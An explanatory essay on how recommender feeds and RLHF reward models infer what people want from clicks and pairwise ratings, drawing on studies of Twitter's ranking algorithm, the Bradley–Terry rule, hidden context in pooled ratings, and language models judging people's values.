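If Anna looks at pictures of grand hotels on her phone every evening, a social media company will probably show her more of them. Its software has no record of her darned socks. Its engineers only need to predict whether she will tap on the next picture, so they don't have to decide whether her week by the sea is a lapse or what she really wants.

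Social media feeds learn from clicks and other signs of attention, while companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of pairs of answers. In both cases engineers turn behaviour into numbers, treat higher numbers as better, and build a system to raise them. Economists infer preferences from purchases in much the same way, but these systems do it for millions of people and then act on the results.

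### From a click to a preference

When someone opens her social media feed, software estimates how likely she is to respond to each available post and ranks the posts by those estimates. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of response, including replying to a tweet, sharing it, watching its video, and staying on it for at least two minutes.

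The reasoning follows revealed preference theory. A user who stayed on a tweet could have scrolled past it, so she presumably wanted to see it. But she may have stayed because it made her angry, or left it on the screen while she answered the door.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether people want what Twitter's algorithm shows them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each participant, and covered the page so that participants didn't see them early. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each participant followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

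On average, participants liked the tweets picked by Twitter's algorithm slightly better than the latest tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less than the latest political tweets (by 0.18 standard deviations). The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations). Although the algorithm was worse at choosing political tweets that participants said they wanted, Twitter's own experiments had found that it kept people on the platform longer.

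The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The algorithm also partly influences the comparison, because people often follow accounts it has shown them.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that follows what people say they want. From the twenty or so tweets each participant had judged, they kept the ten that the participant wanted most. These were less angry and hostile than the algorithm's ten. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own political side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Someone who values fair debate might be unhappy with such a feed, even though it follows her answers. The simulation can't show what a full feed of this kind would contain, because it used only about twenty tweets per person, about half of them picked by the algorithm.

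### Predicting behaviour and inferring what people want

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that designers often confuse predicting what people will do with working out the state of mind behind it. They imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The pantry reliably reorders milk, but its owner can't resist Doritos and used to limit himself by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry registers each empty bag and orders larger ones. It predicts what he will eat very accurately, but he ends up eating far more Doritos than he wants to.

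With more data, the pantry would predict his eating even better without getting any closer to what he wants. Kleinberg et al. compare the problem to sonar, which records only how long a sound takes to return. A submarine's crew can convert that time into a distance because physicists know how fast sound travels in water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. To infer what someone wants from what he eats, we would need an equally explicit model of how wants lead to behaviour, and psychologists have few of these. The theorem that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, is a more extreme version of the same problem.

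The problem also affects software that imitates experts. Programs that read X-rays usually learn from radiologists' judgements of earlier ones. Some research suggests that radiologists make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. The program will learn to reproduce the judgements they made when tired along with the rest.

Kleinberg et al. also describe a 2022 audit of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues. The main feed ranked posts by white users' Black friends lower than posts by their white friends, and did the reverse for Black users, even after allowing for how much the content interested each user. When asked directly, users valued both groups' posts about equally. The list of suggested new friends, which learns from more deliberate choices, did not show the pattern. Facebook users' answers showed less preference for their own group than the feed did,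 whereas on Twitter, asking users seemed to reveal a stronger preference for their own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side on reflection as well as by reflex.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show that a company could make this mistake even if it cared only about its users' welfare. The user in the model has a thoughtful side, which wants to read a certain number of posts and then do something else, and an impulsive side, which moves on to the next tempting post before the thoughtful side can object.

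Suppose each post she wants to read is worth 1.5 to her, each extra post is worth nothing, and reading any post takes time that would be worth 1 to her elsewhere. The table shows an average visit to three versions of a feed.

| Feed | Posts she wants | Extra posts she reads on impulse | Length of visit | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More interesting | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
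| More tempting | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen her visit from 11 posts to 14. A company that measures only visit length will count them as equal improvements, although one makes her better off and the other worse off. If the feed became tempting enough to add six extra posts, her net benefit would be −1, and she would do better to delete the app. The model can therefore explain why some heavy users suddenly quit.

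Kleinberg et al. suggest comparing different kinds of behaviour, since people often click without thinking but are more deliberate when they read an article to the end or comment on it. A company could also survey a small sample of users, learn from their answers which behaviour reflects what people want, and apply this to everyone else. For example, if a survey found that fifty-year-olds regret eating Doritos and teenage athletes don't, whoever stocks a pantry could treat the two groups differently.

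These remedies assume that the thoughtful side's preferences are the person's real ones. This normative assumption is sensible for the man with the pantry, but less obviously right for Anna, whose thoughtful side may be repeating what her parents told her about money.

Feeds may also change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences by interacting with such systems. If a feed shows a man so many videos of expensive cars that he comes to want one, he will then say in a survey that the feed gives him what he wants. The paper concludes that satisfying people's expressed preferences doesn't show whether a system respects their agency or shapes their wants. To find out, researchers would need to know what the man wanted before he used the feed, or compare him with similar people who never used it.

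### Training a chatbot on comparisons

Companies that make chatbots ask people for judgements, so they don't have to guess what a click means. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Engineers use many of these choices to build a *reward model*, a program that scores any answer, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. They call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

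To get from choices to numbers, they usually assume the *Bradley–Terry rule*:

chance of preferring A to B = e^(reward of A) / (e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B))

This is the Boltzmann model of a nearly rational person, applied to two options with β equal to 1. Only the difference between the rewards matters, since adding 10 to both leaves the chance unchanged. We can infer this difference from the raters' choices, because it equals the natural logarithm of the odds. If 75 per cent of raters pick A, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference is about 1.1. If 90 per cent do, the odds are 9 to 1 and the difference is about 2.2. As with Thurstone's comparisons of offences, the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C should equal the difference between A and C.

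If 50 per cent of raters pick A, the rule gives A and B equal rewards, whether the raters are indifferent or divided. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her novel is any good, and A is a frank answer and B a gentle one. The chatbot can give either answer if the raters all think the two equally good. But if half of them firmly believe in frankness and the other half in gentleness, either answer will disappoint many people, and the chatbot would do better to ask the woman which she wants.

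Comparisons with other answers can help to separate an answer that divides raters from one that everyone finds middling. An answer that half the raters love and half hate will win about half of its comparisons, whether the other answer is good or bad, while a middling answer will beat the bad ones and lose to the good ones.

### What happens when engineers pool the ratings

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's data. This usually includes the rater's identity, mood and reading of the instructions. They prove that pooling such ratings under the Bradley–Terry rule ranks answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is, in effect, the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other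 answers. The proof assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair equally often.

In an example with three answers, 60 per cent of raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A to it. Without C in the comparisons, A would have come first. Whoever picks the answers to compare can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's opinion. Raters can also change the winner. If the 60 per cent falsely rank B last, B's average drops to 40 per cent, C's rises to 50, and A, their favourite, wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have a reason to misreport their preferences like this.

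Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company asking users of its college-application advice chatbot whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would slightly prefer to see something else. Suppose they make up 80 per cent of users and lose 1 unit each from seeing the information, while each of the poorer students gains 10. The average user then gains 1.2 units (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). But the comparisons record only that 80 per cent are against seeing it, so leaving it out gets a reward about 1.4 higher.

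Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from pooled comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Pooling does less harm when the hidden differences affect every answer in the same way, because the rewards then usually give the same ranking as average benefit. Average benefit is not always the right standard either, since, as they point out, it could be dangerous to cater to the few people with the most extreme preferences. They propose estimating a range of scores for each answer, which would at least show engineers where hidden context matters.

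### The observers behind a reward model

Several groups of people influence a reward model before anyone uses the chatbot it helps train. Some write the guidelines for raters, others choose the questions and candidate answers, and the raters compare the answers. Engineers then choose the rule that turns these comparisons into rewards and decide whether to pool everyone's ratings.

The guidelines given to raters affect what a rating means. In a dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues use, raters compared some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A rater who picked a polite refusal as the more harmless answer may only have thought that it fitted the instructions better, and would not necessarily prefer to receive a refusal herself. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize training methods for often treating such judgements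 as people's overall preferences.

We often know little about the raters. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their training had aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes this remark in a review of 94 papers on making AI systems follow human values. Only 29 of the papers gave the number of raters, usually fewer than a hundred, and 91 per cent did not say which people's values the system should follow. Some researchers replaced the raters with language models, so the values of the people who trained those models could also affect the result.

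### Whether preferences can stand in for values

Smart and colleagues judged that 82 per cent of the papers treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. They selected frequently cited papers from 2016 to 2024, so newer work may differ. The figures are also approximate. The reviewers agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined value, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22.

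Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference ranks two options but doesn't include the reason for the ranking. For example, a rater who picks the shorter of two answers may be in a hurry, or she may have found the longer one condescending. A long but respectful answer would suit her only in the second case, and we can't tell which case it is from the choice alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think we need to model people's reasons to predict what they will want in new situations.

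They suggest describing a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty and kindness, weighs those standards against each other as far as she can, and then decides. Sometimes she can't weigh them, as when she can't say whether it is better to risk poverty in a democracy or to move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A model that gives each option a single number has to rank one above the other or treat them as exactly equal.

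*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that preferences mix values with everything else that affects behaviour. A woman who puts her career before her relationships may make the same choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Economists have proposed leaving out choices people make under conditions such as addiction, but someone then has to decide which conditions count.

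Edelman and colleagues also argue that researchers need a theory of value to decide what to ask. A thousand possible answers make 499,500 pairs, far too many for one person to compare. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher could ask whether they would tell a hurtful truth or keep a promise under pressure. But the researcher would pick those questions only if he already understood integrity.

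This argument is convincing for the first set of questions, but the researcher's theory doesn't have to be complete at the start. If people complain that none of the choices involves privacy, he can add some that do, although he has to understand the complaint to write good ones.

### The case for preferences

Comparisons are easy to collect because a rater doesn't have to describe her values or even have words for them. They also make the reward model easy to test, since engineers can hold back some of the comparisons and check whether the model predicts them. Edelman and colleagues imagine an assistant that works out that a user who asks about health cares about "vitality and joy", not living as long as possible. That might be more useful to know, but it is harder to check. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that utility functions are useful partly because they are compact, and want any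 replacement to be compact too.

When a system simply follows people's choices, they also judge for themselves what matters, and nobody else has to approve of their reasons. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to separate values such as love and responsibility from tastes, passing fads and addictions. Someone would have to make that distinction, and might classify a man's evening pipe as an addiction when he smokes it out of loyalty to his father.

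That is a good argument for a system that learns from his own considered choices, but it is weaker for a chatbot that learned from strangers following a company's guidelines. It is weaker still in the example of the pantry full of Doritos. But the critics have less to offer in practice. Edelman and colleagues describe their alternative as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

Companies also write down values as principles for a chatbot to follow. Edelman and colleagues think this leaves too much to the model's interpretation. For example, a system that enforces a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority who describe themselves with a slur. How serious this is depends on how well language models understand values.

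### Language models as judges of what people value

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people praise, blame and explain themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned roughly what many evaluative words mean, since they often use them appropriately, though they combine concepts less reliably. In the Twitter audit, GPT-4 labelled the emotions and hostility in tweets, and its labels led to broadly the same findings as the participants' own judgements. A language model may therefore often be able to tell which cases a word like "chaste" covers, which Clara found difficult.

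But someone can know what a value word covers without knowing who holds the value. Models can also have trouble using what they know about a person. In *SimpleToM* (2024), a test with short stories, larger models usually worked out what a character was aware of but did much worse at predicting what the character would do. The gap was at least 30 per cent, even for GPT-5, which a later version tested. A model might recognise that a shopper can't see the mould inside a sealed packet, yet predict that she will put it back on the shelf. The stories are about knowledge, but a model could similarly recognise that someone values thrift and still fail to predict what she will buy.

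More recent work uses language models to infer people's values from conversations. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants chatted casually with a chatbot, and a language model then linked one person's chat about a rodeo to stimulation and tradition, and another's guilt about a PhD to achievement and self-direction. The participants also completed Schwartz's latest portrait questionnaire, so researchers can compare the two sets of results. Any mismatch could come from the model, the questionnaire, or a conversation that never touched on what mattered to the person.

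In *Value Faces* (2026), twelve models read 245 conversations and rated how strongly each author showed ten of Schwartz's values, from 1 to 5. When two models rated the same value in the same conversation, their ratings differed by 0.84 points on average.

Whether that is close depends on how much of the scale the models used. Two models that picked grades at random from 1 to 5 would differ by 1.6 points on average, but by only about 0.89 if they picked from 3, 4 and 5. The instructions make low grades less likely, because they reserve 1 for authors who actively reject a value and provide a separate code for values that never come up. Even close agreement would not show that the models are right about the authors, since they may make the same mistakes, as Marta and her friend did.

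Researchers also have to tell a model what counts as evidence. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a language model to rate how strongly a chatbot's answers express each of 19 values. It tells the model to ignore the names of values and judge only the recommendations, actions, trade-offs and reasoning. An answer that claims to support benevolence gets no credit unless it recommends caring for or helping particular people. The rule makes sense for a chatbot, which can easily repeat a word from its prompt, but it would be too strict for people, whose statements about their values are often good evidence.

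Models might also attribute their own values to people, as people do to strangers. *Value Portrait* (2025) tested 44 models and found that most prioritised benevolence, security and self-direction in their own answers. Models that attribute their own values to people should rate them too high on these values. But a model's own answers don't show which way its mistakes about people go, because it can favour benevolence and still describe a selfish man accurately.

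The method that separates accuracy from projection in Nora and Per's case needs raters with different values. A single model's own score is the same no matter whom it judges, so researchers would have to compare several models with different leanings and see whether each one overrates people on the values it favours.

They would also need a fair standard of comparison. Most people rate benevolence high and power low, so a program that gave everyone the average profile would look fairly accurate without using anything they wrote. We can conclude that a model has learned something about a particular man only if it describes him better than that profile does. It might do so for the pipe smoker if he mentioned his father in a conversation, since his tobacco purchases would never reveal that detail. If he didn't mention his father, the model could still be used to ask him why he smokes a pipe.
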